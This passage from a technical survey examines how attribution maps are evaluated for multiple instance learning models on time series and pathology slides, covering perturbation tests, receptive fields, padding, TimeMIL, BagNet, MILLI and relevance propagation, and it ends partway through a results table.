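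Most tests on time series replace points instead of removing them, which keeps the length and timing intact but means choosing what to replace them with. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tried zeros, random noise, local averages and other replacements on four UCR data sets. They replaced the most important points first, then the least important first, and took the average difference in predicted probability between the two orders. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 for a ranking that makes no difference. For one InceptionTime network on the Wafer data set, the same maps scored 0.28 when the replacement was zero and −0.20 when it was noise, so the choice of replacement determined whether they looked good or worse than useless.

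The results also varied between classes. On another data set, FordA, one post-hoc method averaged 0.205 with zeros as the replacement. Baer and colleagues then subtracted a penalty of half the difference between the two classes' scores, which left almost exactly zero. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about 0. They suggest that a network can learn to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. If the network already classifies a flat line at zero as class 0, flattening part of a class 0 series will not lower the probability of class 0, even if that part was important to the prediction. Early and colleagues remove points instead of replacing them, so these numbers do not carry over directly to AOPCR. But AOPCR is also an average over all classes, so a similar imbalance could go unnoticed.

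### Known locations are not a perfect check either

Another way to test the scores is to plant evidence in the data instead of removing parts of the input. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) does this for forecasting models because tests on real data depend on judgement calls about how to alter the input. However, this tests whether a map finds the planted evidence, and the model may be using something else.

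Sparse maps show the problem in a mild form. For the cutoff signature in WebTraffic, MILLET's scores were high mainly where traffic collapsed and where it recovered. The flat stretch between those edges adds little information once the model has detected them. Suppose a cutoff lasts ten points and a model uses only the first two and the last two. A map that ranks those four points first, followed by six points outside the cutoff, has an NDCG@n of 0.56 even if it describes the model perfectly. Early and colleagues think this sparsity explains why class activation mapping, whose maps are less sparse, slightly beat MILLET on NDCG@n with InceptionTime.

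*AnchorMoE* (2026) proposes an interpretable classifier for time series and evaluates it with a test that could penalise a faithful map. In two of its synthetic data sets, each class has one or two short patterns and a weak shift along the whole of one channel. The answer key includes the patterns but not the shift. This is meant to check that maps pick out the short patterns, but the shift also differs between classes, so a model could use it, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. For real data, the paper keeps only the 20% of time steps with the highest scores and trains a separate classifier on them. This avoids testing a network on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but it measures how much information those steps hold for a new model, not how much the original model relied on them.

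If both kinds of test work well, they should at least agree on simple data. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked this on eight synthetic data sets in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series had 150 points of noise and one added feature, such as a pulse or a sine wave. Both classes had the same type of feature, but in class 1 it was either stronger or longer. The researchers scored maps from three post-hoc methods by how well the maps located the feature and by how far the prediction fell when the researchers replaced the top-ranked points.

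The maps were better for class 1 on seven of the eight data sets by the first measure, but better for class 0 on six of the eight by the second. Within each data set and class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map that located the feature well was hardly more likely to pass the replacement test. Part of the disagreement may come from the task. A series with a short pulse belongs to its class partly because it lacks a long one, and the answer key cannot mark a feature that is absent. Still, the measures disagreed under about the easiest conditions possible, with one feature, two classes and mostly accurate networks.

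### Sixty comparisons on slides

Slide models are better suited to removal tests. Their encoders usually process each patch separately, and the models already accept bags of any size, so a removed patch doesn't have to be replaced with anything. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that removing patches therefore does not create unfamiliar inputs. This is convincing for the first few removals, but by the end of the test a slide of thousands of patches has shrunk to a few dozen, chosen by their map scores to be as one-sided as possible. Few training slides look like that.

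Their test, patch flipping, sorts the patches of a slide by score and divides them into 100 groups. It removes the groups from the highest to the lowest, then starts again and removes them from the lowest to the highest. After each step, it records the model's output. The final score is

SRG = average output, lowest removed first − average output, highest removed first

SRG stands for "symmetric relevance gain". With a good map, the output drops quickly in the first run and stays high for as long as possible in the second. Unlike AOPCR, the test covers the whole ranking, including the evidence against a class.

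Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared six kinds of map:

- the attention weights
- "Single", which is the model's prediction for a bag that contains only the patch in question
- layer-wise relevance propagation, the method from section four
- integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to a patch along a path from a neutral input to the real one
- the gradient multiplied by the input
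- the squared gradient

They used ten data sets: four for classification, two for predicting a number such as a gene's activity, and four for predicting survival. Combining these with two patch encoders and three types of model (attention, transformer and Mamba, another network that shares information between patches) gave 60 settings. In each setting, they ranked the six maps and a random one for every slide, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). All seven maps for a slide explained the same model, so the scale of its output could not affect the ranking.

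Single had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by relevance propagation at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. The other three methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention did somewhat better in classification than elsewhere, but in several settings it was hard to distinguish from the random map. Relevance propagation was the best method for transformers, and Single was usually the best for the other two types of model.

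The benchmark did not include additive models, but its results for attention models are relevant to scoring before pooling. A lone patch always has a softmax weight of 1, so with a linear output layer, Single gives the instance prediction w · z + b, before attention scales it. Relevance propagation gives the contribution, a × w · z. The benchmark therefore compared three of the four quantities from section one, and the two signed ones, instance predictions and contributions, did much better than the attention weights. Instance predictions often did slightly better than contributions. The formula above makes this less surprising, because removing a patch lowers the output only if the patch's score is above the slide's logit, whatever the sign of its contribution. Single may also benefit because the last steps of the test use very small bags, which resemble the one-patch bags that produced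 its scores.

The same researchers also tested localisation on four breast cancer slides, using measurements of individual genes' activity at each patch instead of a pathologist's outlines. They trained transformers to predict a gene's total activity in a small region of tissue, without showing them the values for single patches, and then compared the maps with those values. For the gene FASN, the maps from the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention maps did worse for both genes. Four slides and two genes, chosen partly because a model could learn to predict them, are a small sample. But the test has an advantage over most others, because the bag label was a sum of known instance values and the right answer did not depend on anyone's judgement.

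### Taking the tumour out

Removing patches can also test a medical hypothesis directly, without a map. HIPPO, a method from Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, adds patches to a slide or removes them, then compares the predictions before and after. It selects the patches using an expert's annotations, a model's attention or an automatic search. In their main experiment, they trained attention models to detect metastases, using six patch encoders.

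The model with the UNI encoder classified all 129 test slides correctly. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then removed every patch that touched a tumour from the 49 cancerous slides, so the correct answer for each became "no metastasis". The model still predicted cancer for 27% of them, and for 41% of those that had contained large metastases. When the researchers also removed a margin of about a millimetre around each tumour, the 27% fell to 12%. The model had evidently learned to use the tissue around a tumour as well as the tumour itself.

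This may be a reasonable cue, since tumours change the tissue around them, or it may be a poorly learned boundary. Either way, a faithful map of this model would partly highlight tissue outside the pathologist's outlines, which would count as an error in a test of localisation. The surrounding tissue could even lead the model to predict cancer without any tumour present. When the researchers added a ring of this tissue to healthy slides, the rings from 10 of the 49 cancerous slides had this effect on average.

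They also tested the opposite question, whether a tumour is enough for a positive prediction. They added all the tumour patches from one cancerous slide at a time to each of 80 healthy slides, and the UNI model detected cancer in 98% of the 3,920 combinations. But when they added only one particular tumour patch, 128 micrometres across, the model missed the cancer in 33 of the 80 slides. Models with three of the other encoders detected it in all 80, although all three had been less accurate on the original slides.

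HIPPO can also test a suspicion raised by an attention map. A model with another encoder, CTransPath, had missed the cancer in one slide, and its attention was concentrated on fatty tissue. The map alone could not show whether the fat had caused the mistake. Removing the fat corrected the prediction. The researchers then added the same fat to the 42 cancerous slides that this model had classified correctly, which changed only one prediction.

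## Which part of the input a score refers to

Most slide encoders process each patch separately, so removing a patch also removes everything its score was based on. In a time series, the score at a time point comes from an embedding that usually also depends on the surrounding readings. The score can be exactly what that embedding added to the logit, even when the reading responsible for that contribution is at a different time point.

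### How far an embedding reaches

A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the series. It computes each output from as many neighbouring inputs as the filter has weights. The FCN encoder, from *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016), has three such layers, with filters of 8, 5 and 3 weights. After the first layer, each output depends on 8 readings. The second layer combines five neighbouring outputs, but the readings behind them overlap, so it adds only 4. The third layer adds 2 more, so each final output depends on 14 readings.

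This total is the receptive field. For d layers whose filters move one point at a time, Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, give the formula

receptive field = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + … + (k_d − 1)

where k is the length of each layer's filter. ResNet repeats FCN's three layers three times. InceptionTime stacks six modules, each with filters of 10, 20 and 40 points side by side, and the longest ones set the limit. The last column converts the results into hours of the WebTraffic data, which has a reading every ten minutes.

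| Encoder | Filter lengths | Receptive field | On WebTraffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCN | 8, 5, 3 | 14 points | 2 h 20 min |
| ResNet | 8, 5, 3, three times over | 40 points | 6 h 40 min |
| InceptionTime | 40, six times over | 235 points | 39 h 10 min |

These are upper limits. A path through only InceptionTime's shortest filters covers 55 points, and both ResNet and InceptionTime have shortcut connections that skip whole blocks of layers. A trained network may therefore depend mostly on nearby readings, although its design does not guarantee this.

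Wang and colleagues used class activation maps to find "the contributing region in the raw data". This reading of the map is fairly safe for FCN, because the evidence for a score is at most about seven points away from it. For InceptionTime, the evidence could be about 117 points away in either direction, which is more than 19 hours of web traffic.

### Evidence at one point, score at another

This example uses an invented series of six readings with a single spike. The encoder has one filter, which is three points long. The classifier uses each embedding unchanged as the score, and pooling takes the average. The table compares three possible filters.

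| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Score, filter copies the current reading | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score, filter copies the previous reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score, filter averages three readings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three models compute the same logit for every series that starts and ends with a zero. Training on bag labels for such series therefore does not favour the first filter, although only its map puts the whole score on the spike.

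The second model would also do badly on a removal test. Its highest score is at point 4, where the reading is 0. Removing that point leaves the spike in place and raises the logit from 1.0 to 1.2, because the same total is now divided by five instead of six.

Something like the case in the third row happens in practice. A spike in WebTraffic lasts for one reading, but Early and colleagues found that MILLET's scores highlighted the regions around the spikes. Other kinds of evidence have no single correct location. For example, any nearby embedding that covers both a premature heartbeat and the beat before it could reasonably receive the score.

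MILLET's results don't show whether a wider receptive field produces vaguer maps. Of the three encoders, InceptionTime had the lowest removal scores on the UCR archive but the best localisation on WebTraffic, and the encoders differ in more than their receptive fields.

A wide receptive field may even have helped on WebTraffic. Apart from the spikes, the signatures occupy windows of 36 to 288 points, with every length equally likely. FCN's receptive field is too short for any of these windows, ResNet's is long enough for 2% of them, and InceptionTime's for 79%. An encoder that covers only a small part of a slow drift is unlikely to distinguish it from the normal daily rise. Training the same network with different filter lengths and comparing the maps would be a better test.

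### Padding at the ends

Near the ends of a series, filters extend beyond the data, so the network needs values to fill the gap. The original encoders used zeros, which biased the models towards the ends (section five). Suppose every reading in a series is 5, and a filter subtracts the previous reading from the next one. Its output is 0 throughout the middle, but 5 − 0 = 5 at the first point and 0 − 5 = −5 at the last. A classifier that relies on sudden changes would then give strong scores to both ends, even though the readings never change.

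MILLET pads a series by repeating its first and last readings, which makes the filter's output in the example 0 everywhere. Zero padding is less of a problem when the data have a mean of zero, as the UCR series do after standardisation, but a series can still start or end far from its mean. The deeper layers also pad their inputs, and zero may be an unusual value for those inputs.

Padding can affect embeddings at both ends of a series, and their total number is the receptive field minus one. Of the 1,008 embeddings for a WebTraffic series, that is 13 for FCN and 234, nearly a quarter, for InceptionTime. In a series of 234 points or fewer, padding can affect every InceptionTime embedding.

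The benefit of the new padding seems to depend heavily on the data. In the experiment that added MILLET's components one at a time on three data sets, FaceAll accounted for about 92% of the gain in AOPCR from the new padding. Its AOPCR rose from 0.63 to 4.02 and its balanced accuracy from 0.911 to 0.967, while both measures changed little on the other two data sets. Copying the boundary value also makes a series that begins in the middle of a steep rise appear to start from a plateau. Early and colleagues suggest that other kinds of padding may suit some problems better.

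### Adding the position

A convolutional encoder computes the same embedding for a pattern wherever it occurs in the time series, except near the ends. This is a problem if a peak at night means something different from a peak at noon. MILLET therefore adds a positional encoding to each embedding after the encoder. The encoding is a fixed list of 128 numbers that identifies the time point and is computed from sine and cosine waves of different lengths.

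Early and colleagues point out that plain averaging would lose this information. With MILLET's linear classifier, the same is true of instance pooling. If p is the positional encoding of a time point, its score for one class is

w · (z + p) + b = w · z + w · p + b

The term w · p depends on the position but not on the data. When instance pooling averages the scores, these terms contribute the same constant for every series of a given length, so the model still cannot treat a peak differently because it occurs at night. But the term still adds the same wave to every series' map. Some of the rises and falls on the map may therefore have nothing to do with the readings, and how many depends on the size of the wave.

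Position is useful with attention weights because the scoring network can learn to give the same pattern more weight at one time than at another. In the experiment with conjunctive pooling on three data sets, positional encoding raised balanced accuracy from 0.870 to 0.900 on BeetleFly and slightly lowered it on the other two. AOPCR fell on all three.

### TimeMIL

MILLET's pooling step processes each embedding separately, so only the encoder can combine information from different time points. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) object in *TimeMIL* that this neglects the dependence between time points, and they let all time points exchange information during pooling.

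TimeMIL starts with an InceptionTime encoder and treats each embedding as a token, the unit that a transformer processes. It adds a class token, which belongs to no time point. The tokens pass through two transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens and updates each token with a weighted sum of information from all of them. The classifier receives only the class token. The attention map consists of the softmax weights that the class token assigns to the time points.

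Self-attention alone ignores order, so TimeMIL also needs positional encodings. It slides three sets of learned filters along the embeddings and adds the results, instead of using fixed waves. Each filter is a wavelet, a short wave that fades out on both sides, and training adjusts its width and position. This is another convolution, so it gives a token more information about the order of its neighbours than about its place in the whole series, and it extends the receptive field further.

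Chen and colleagues tested TimeMIL on 28 data sets from the UEA archive, in which each time point has several variables. On 26 of them, its average accuracy was 0.774, compared with 0.726 for the next best method, TodyNet. Over 40% of that lead comes from two data sets with 15 test series each. On both, TimeMIL classified 11 series correctly and TodyNet classified 7. On PenDigits, TimeMIL scored 0.600, while all ten competitors scored at least 0.939. In a second comparison on ten data sets, TimeMIL scored 0.777 and the runner-up, ModernTCN, scored 0.742.

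The comparison of pooling methods on the same 26 data sets is more informative.

| Pooling | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Average | 0.715 |
| Attention | 0.739 |
| Conjunctive | 0.746 |
| TimeMIL without positional encoding | 0.761 |
| TimeMIL with fixed waves | 0.763 |
| TimeMIL with wavelets | 0.774 |

Exchanging information between time points seems to improve accuracy, and the wavelets improve it further. But the exchange makes the attention map harder to interpret. In the first block, the token at point 50 may take in information from point 3. In the second, the class token may then give its highest weight to the token at point 50. A map of those weights would highlight point 50, although the evidence is at point 3.

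The first block's weights don't have this problem, because the tokens have not yet exchanged information through self-attention. But these weights still refer to embeddings with InceptionTime's wide receptive field. In 11 of the 28 data sets, the series have at most 100 points, so every embedding can depend on the whole series before the transformer begins. The map also depends on which block and attention head are used, since each block has eight heads with their own weights.

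Chen and colleagues concluded that TimeMIL locates patterns accurately because its attention maps for one artificial and two real data sets had high weights on visible patterns. The real data sets have labels only for whole series, so nobody can check that conclusion on them. Attention weights also don't show which class a time point affects or whether it counts for or against that class, and TimeMIL makes no predictions for single time points that would show this. Its attention maps are best treated as suggestions of where to look. Changing the readings there and rerunning the model would show whether they affect the prediction, and relevance propagation, described in section four, can trace the exchange between tokens backwards.

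### Scores that depend only on a small patch

The limit can also be built into the network. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50, a common image classifier, so that each embedding depends only on a small square of the image. Their model, BagNet, computes class scores for every square and averages them, regardless of where the squares are. They call it a bag-of-features model, but the calculation is the same as instance pooling with overlapping patches as instances.

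With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image classifiers, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, accuracy fell to about that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. But nothing outside a square can affect its score, whatever the network has learned. MILLET with InceptionTime and TimeMIL both lack this guarantee. Even in BagNet, though, the score applies to the whole square rather than to the pixel at its centre.

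Small patches suit diseases whose visible signs are small. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* applies a sparse version of BagNet to detect early diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. The model computes a heatmap of local evidence and combines it into a single prediction. Some of the test images came with outlines of the lesions, so the heatmaps could be checked directly against them.

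*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) puts a transformer on top of BagNet to classify retinal images. The sparse version of this hybrid located lesions more precisely than BagNet alone. This is some evidence against strictly limiting each score to its own patch, because self-attention lets information from outside a patch affect its score. A similar hybrid built on ResNet was less precise, and the paper suggests that ResNet's larger receptive field is the likely reason. This comparison isolates the effect of the receptive field better than MILLET's does, but BagNet and ResNet also differ in other ways. In a further comparison, the sparse BagNet hybrid did best on diabetic damage, but the sparse ResNet hybrid was ahead on grading macular degeneration, another disease of the retina.

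### Larger instances

A single reading rarely means much by itself, so the instances can also be longer stretches of the series, each with one score. *MIHT* (Esteban, Zafra and Ventura, 2026) cuts each series into overlapping windows and treats each window as an instance. Each window covers 21% of the series, and a new one starts every 2%. The classifier is a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that adds a branch only when it has received enough examples to support the choice with confidence.

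The tree first trains on all the windows, each with the label of its series. For every series, the algorithm then selects the four consecutive windows that are most typical of the label according to the tree, trains the tree further on those, and repeats both steps. Each branch tests one reading of one variable at one position in the window, and no encoder mixes in readings from elsewhere, so a window's prediction depends on that window alone.

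To classify a new series, the tree predicts a class for every window, and the series gets the most common class. The map highlights the four consecutive windows with the highest probability of that class, which cover about 27% of the series. These windows are the most typical, but their votes count no more than those of the other windows, which might produce the same result without them. Esteban and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate the highlighted stretches, because the data sets label only whole series.

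On the 26 data sets where both MIHT and the runner-up, DrCIF, produced results, MIHT's average accuracy was 0.592 and DrCIF's was 0.589. The gap across all 28 data sets is wider, 0.597 to 0.547, mainly because DrCIF's average counts its two missing results as zeros. Equal accuracy would be a good result for MIHT, because MIHT's tree is far easier to inspect than DrCIF's ensemble.

*INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses an algorithm called PELT to cut each series into segments of different lengths, placing the boundaries where the statistical behaviour of the series changes. The method does not use multiple instance learning, although it too learns from labels on whole series. It aims to find shapelets, which are short patterns characteristic of a class. A selector network processes each segment separately and either keeps it or sets all its readings to zero. An InceptionTime network classifies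 what remains. The two networks train together, with a penalty for keeping too much.

On 128 UCR data sets, INSHAPE kept an average of 2.4 segments per series and had an accuracy of 0.841. The full version of SoftShape, a similar method that uses the whole series, scored 0.840. The choice of segments affects accuracy. On 18 data sets, accuracy was 0.868 with PELT's segments, compared with 0.799 and 0.767 for two versions with fixed-length segments.

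Readings outside the selected segments can still affect the prediction, although Lee and colleagues argue that it depends exclusively on the selected segments. The classifier never receives these readings, but they help determine where PELT puts the boundaries and which segments the selector rejects, and the classifier can learn from the pattern of zeros. One of the paper's experiments shows that this can happen. With the strongest penalty on the number of boundaries, INSHAPE kept an average of 0.94 segments per series, so it must have kept none for some series. For those series, the classifier received only zeros, so its only information was that the selector had rejected every segment. Average accuracy in that setting was still 0.790.

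INSHAPE's explanations are also coarse. The selected segments cover 49% of a UCR series on average and have no scores showing which segments mattered more or which class each one supported.

### Scores for separate variables

When each time point has several variables, its score doesn't show which variable was responsible. A high score at one moment of a twelve-lead ECG could come from any lead. InceptionTime mixes the variables in its first layer, so they are hard to separate again in the embeddings. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of TimeMIL, and Early and colleagues tested MILLET only on series with one variable.

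MIHT can identify the variable because each branch of its tree tests only one. INSHAPE selects segments separately for each variable but then classifies them all together. Multiple instance learning can also treat every pair of variable and time point as an instance, with one set of attention weights for the variables and another for time. This makes the bags large. For example, each series in the UEA archive's Heartbeat data set has 61 variables and 405 time points, which gives 24,705 instances. For a score to refer strictly to one variable, the encoder would also have to process each variable separately until pooling, so it could no longer compare variables at the same moment.

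## When the evidence lies in a combination of instances

Some labels depend on a pair of instances. Suppose a bag of handwritten digits is positive only if it contains both a 4 and a 7. Neither digit is enough alone, so it is hard to say what score each should have. Tissue slides may pose the same problem. A gene mutation can change the tumour, the tissue around it and healthy tissue, and Hense and colleagues argue that a model may have to consider all of these together to predict the mutation reliably.

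### What a sum of scores can represent

Suppose a model gives every 4 one fixed score and every 7 another, and averages the scores in a bag to get its logit. The logit of a bag with two 4s is then the score of a 4, and the logit of a bag with two 7s is the score of a 7. The logit of a bag with one of each is exactly halfway between them. Only this mixed bag should be positive, but its logit can't be higher than both of the others, whatever the two scores are. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it shifts all three logits equally.

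The four-class digit bags from section four avoid this problem, although one of their classes requires both an 8 and a 9. The model has a separate logit for each combination, and simple addition is then enough. These invented scores work:

| | "Neither" | "8 only" | "9 only" | "Both" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Each 8 adds | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Each 9 adds | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |

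For a bag with three 8s and one 9, the totals are −6, 4, −4 and 6, so the model chooses "both". The same scores give the right class for any number of 8s and 9s. If the only labels were "both" and "not both", no fixed scores would classify the same bags correctly.

Additive MIL is slightly more flexible than a sum of fixed scores. Its softmax attention weights depend on the whole bag, so the contribution of a 4 can change a little when a 7 is present.

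### Keeping one instance or removing one

Post-hoc methods can explain a model that combines instances in more complicated ways. Early, Evers and Ramchurn proposed three simple ones, which all use the fact that these models accept bags of any size:

- Single runs the model on a bag that contains only one instance and uses the predicted probability of the class as that instance's score.
- One Removed runs the model on the bag without the instance and uses the drop in probability.
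- Combined averages the two scores.

Suppose a perfect model outputs 1 for positive bags and 0 for negative ones, and a bag contains one 4, one 7 and some irrelevant digits. The table shows the score of the 4, which is the same as the score of the 7.

| Rule for a positive bag | Single | One Removed | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When either the 4 or the 7 is enough, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so One Removed gives both digits a score of 0, as if the bag contained no evidence. When the rule requires both digits, Single misses them because neither is enough on its own. Combined detects the digits in both cases, but its scores are the same in both, so they don't show whether the model needs both digits or just one.

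### MILLI

MILLI, the fourth method that Early, Evers and Ramchurn proposed, tests each instance in the company of others. It has four steps:

1. Rank the instances by their Single scores.
2. Draw random subsets of the bag, with each instance's chance of inclusion depending on its rank.
3. Run the model on every subset.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the list of instances in the subset.

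For a bag of k instances, the formula is

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_k z_k

where z is 1 if the subset includes the instance and 0 if not. The coefficients φ₁ to φ_k are the scores. The fit minimises the squared error and gives each subset a weight, which is the average inclusion chance of its members. LIME and SHAP fit the same kind of formula, but they give all subsets of the same size equal weight, whatever instances they contain.

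Two settings determine how an instance's chance of being included in a subset varies with its rank. For the digit bags, the chosen settings gave the top-ranked digit a 5% chance and the lowest-ranked ones more than 90%, so an average subset had 16 of about 30 digits. For images of colon tissue, an average subset had two patches. The best settings favoured low-ranked instances on every data set. Early, Evers and Ramchurn suggest that unimportant instances need more samples because their effects are small and hard to measure.

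Sampling does not remove the ambiguity in the table above. Fitting MILLI's formula to all four combinations of the 4 and the 7 with equal weights gives both digits a score of 0.5 under either rule. Only the constant φ₀ differs (0.25 for "or" and −0.25 for "and"), and a map of the scores doesn't show it.

### Digits, photographs and colon tissue

Early, Evers and Ramchurn compared the methods on four types of model, training each type ten times. They used a version of NDCG@n that deducts points when an instance that refutes the class ranks near the top. These are the results for the attention models:

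| Scores | Household objects | Four-class digits | Colon tissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Single | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| One Removed | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Combined | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

Across all model types, MILLI averaged 0.942 on the digits, and the models' built-in scores averaged 0.630. A graph network, which passes information between instances, lowered the built-in average with a score of 0.419. On the object photographs, MILLI and Combined were nearly equal, at 0.808 and 0.805.

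On colon tissue, Combined and one version of SHAP averaged 0.827, ahead of MILLI at 0.786 and the built-in scores at 0.740. The label there depends on whether the image contains at least one epithelial cell, so the instances don't interact and testing them separately works well. But about 27% of the instances are positive, or roughly 70 in an average bag of 264. Removing one changes the prediction little, and One Removed averaged only 0.724.

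MILLI's advantage on the digits probably comes from the step that turns logits into probabilities, though Early, Evers and Ramchurn attribute it to interactions between instances. MILLI did just as well on a network that averages instance scores and so has no interactions in its logits. It scored 0.943 there, compared with 0.723 for the network's own instance predictions. An 8 alone is a perfect example of "8 only", so Single gives it a low probability of "both". Adding the same 8 to a bag with a 9 makes "both" much more likely, and MILLI's larger subsets capture this. The differences between class logits from section four might show the same thing without sampling, but the comparison did not include them.

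MILLI had no clear advantage on the removal test, where its average for the digits was 0.186, level with the best versions of SHAP and LIME. Early, Evers and Ramchurn explain that MILLI ranks the most important digits better, which matters most for NDCG@n, and ranks the rest about as well as the other methods. MILLI also benefited from settings tuned to each of these data sets, while the three simple methods have nothing to tune.

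The computation MILLI needs grows quickly with the size of the bag. For C classes, k instances and n subsets, it is proportional to C × n × k², compared with C × k for the simple methods. The slides that Hense and colleagues used had an average of 10,454 patches, about 40 times as many as the colon images. With the same number of subsets, a slide would therefore take about 40 times as much computation as a colon image for the simple methods, and nearly 1,600 times as much for MILLI. MILLI would also need many more subsets than the 1,000 it used for colon tissue, because a formula with 10,000 coefficients has no unique best fit to only 1,000 results. Hense and colleagues consider MILLI practically infeasible for slides.

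### Adjacent Pairs and the price of additivity

Hense and colleagues designed a task called Adjacent Pairs in which the meaning of a digit depends on the rest of the bag. A bag is positive if it contains 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, wherever the two digits are in the bag. A 4 is evidence for the positive class if the bag also contains a 3, and is otherwise irrelevant. A sum of fixed digit scores can't represent this rule, for the same reason it can't represent "4 and 7".

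The *CAR-MIL* paper reports results for this task, the four-class digits, and real slides. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for the bag labels, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Additive MIL | Plain attention | TransMIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-class digits | 97.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Adjacent Pairs | 81.0 | 85.7 | 94.6 |
| Breast cancer type | 93.7 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
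| Lung cancer type | 94.6 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 73.3 | 74.0 | 71.7 |
| Lymph node metastases | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.9 |

The additive model does much better than chance on Adjacent Pairs, probably because bags with many low digits are more likely to contain a pair. It scores 13.6 points below TransMIL, but the two models differ in more than additivity. Its 4.7-point gap to plain attention is a better estimate of how much additivity lowers the score, though a rough one, since the plain attention model's results had a standard deviation of 5.9 over ten training runs. Hense and colleagues trained each model 30 times and found a larger gap, with 77 for the additive model and 88 for plain attention.

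Training seems to explain why plain attention scored lower than TransMIL. CAR-MIL scored 94.1 on Adjacent Pairs, and its prediction branch has the same design as the plain attention model. A model that doesn't share information between instances before pooling can therefore learn the task almost as well as a transformer.

The results on the other digit tasks fit the algebra. In Hense and colleagues' experiments, the additive model was only 2 points behind plain attention on the four-class digits, which a sum can represent, but 8 points behind on the task that compares the number of distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 with the number from 5, 7 and 9. A second 4 should not change that comparison, but a sum of fixed scores counts it again.

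On real slides, the drop in performance was between 0.5 and 3.0 points, and the additive model beat TransMIL on two of the four tasks. These labels may rarely depend on combinations of distant patches, or data sets of fewer than a thousand slides may be too small for any of the models to learn such combinations.

### Tracing the output backwards

Hense and colleagues make three demands on the evidence scores that replace hidden instance labels in xMIL:

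- The score of an instance may depend on the other instances in the bag.
- Its sign shows whether the instance counts for or against the label, and a score of zero means that it is irrelevant.
- Among instances on the same side, a score further from zero means a larger effect.

Single does not meet the first demand, because it gives an instance the same score in every bag. Attention weights do not meet the second. Hense and colleagues therefore use layer-wise relevance propagation, the backward method from section four. A unit i receives a share of the relevance r of every unit j that it feeds into:

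r_i = sum over j of (q_ij / total of all inputs to j) × r_j

where q_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 3 and received +4 from one unit and −1 from another, it passes back +4 and −1. The total stays at 3, so the final scores of the instances add up to the model's output, as they do in an additive model.

An instance's score can still depend on the other instances in the bag. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the bag contains a 4 and b is 1 if it contains a 7. If both digits are present, the unit outputs 1 and passes back 0.5 to each. If the 7 is removed, the unit outputs 0 and passes nothing back to the 4.

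Relevance propagation treats attention weights as constants, so if a 3 affects the prediction only by raising the attention on a 4, the method assigns relevance to the 4 but none to the 3.

Hense and colleagues tested the scores on Adjacent Pairs with the measure from section four, which averages how well a map finds supporting and refuting digits.

| Scores | Attention model | TransMIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
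| Random | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Single | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The additive model's own scores reached 0.71. Relevance propagation was the best method, but Single was only 0.04 behind it on both models, even though Single ignores context, which the task was designed to require. One reason may be that the digits 5 to 9 never matter, so a method can do fairly well by telling low digits from high ones. The models had also not learned the rule perfectly, so a faithful explanation of their predictions will not fully match the ground truth.

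Relevance propagation had a larger advantage on some real slides. Hense and colleagues removed the patches with the highest scores first and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, so a lower area is better.

| Task | Single, attention model | Relevance, attention model | Single, TransMIL | Relevance, TransMIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lymph node metastases | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
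| Lung cancer type | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

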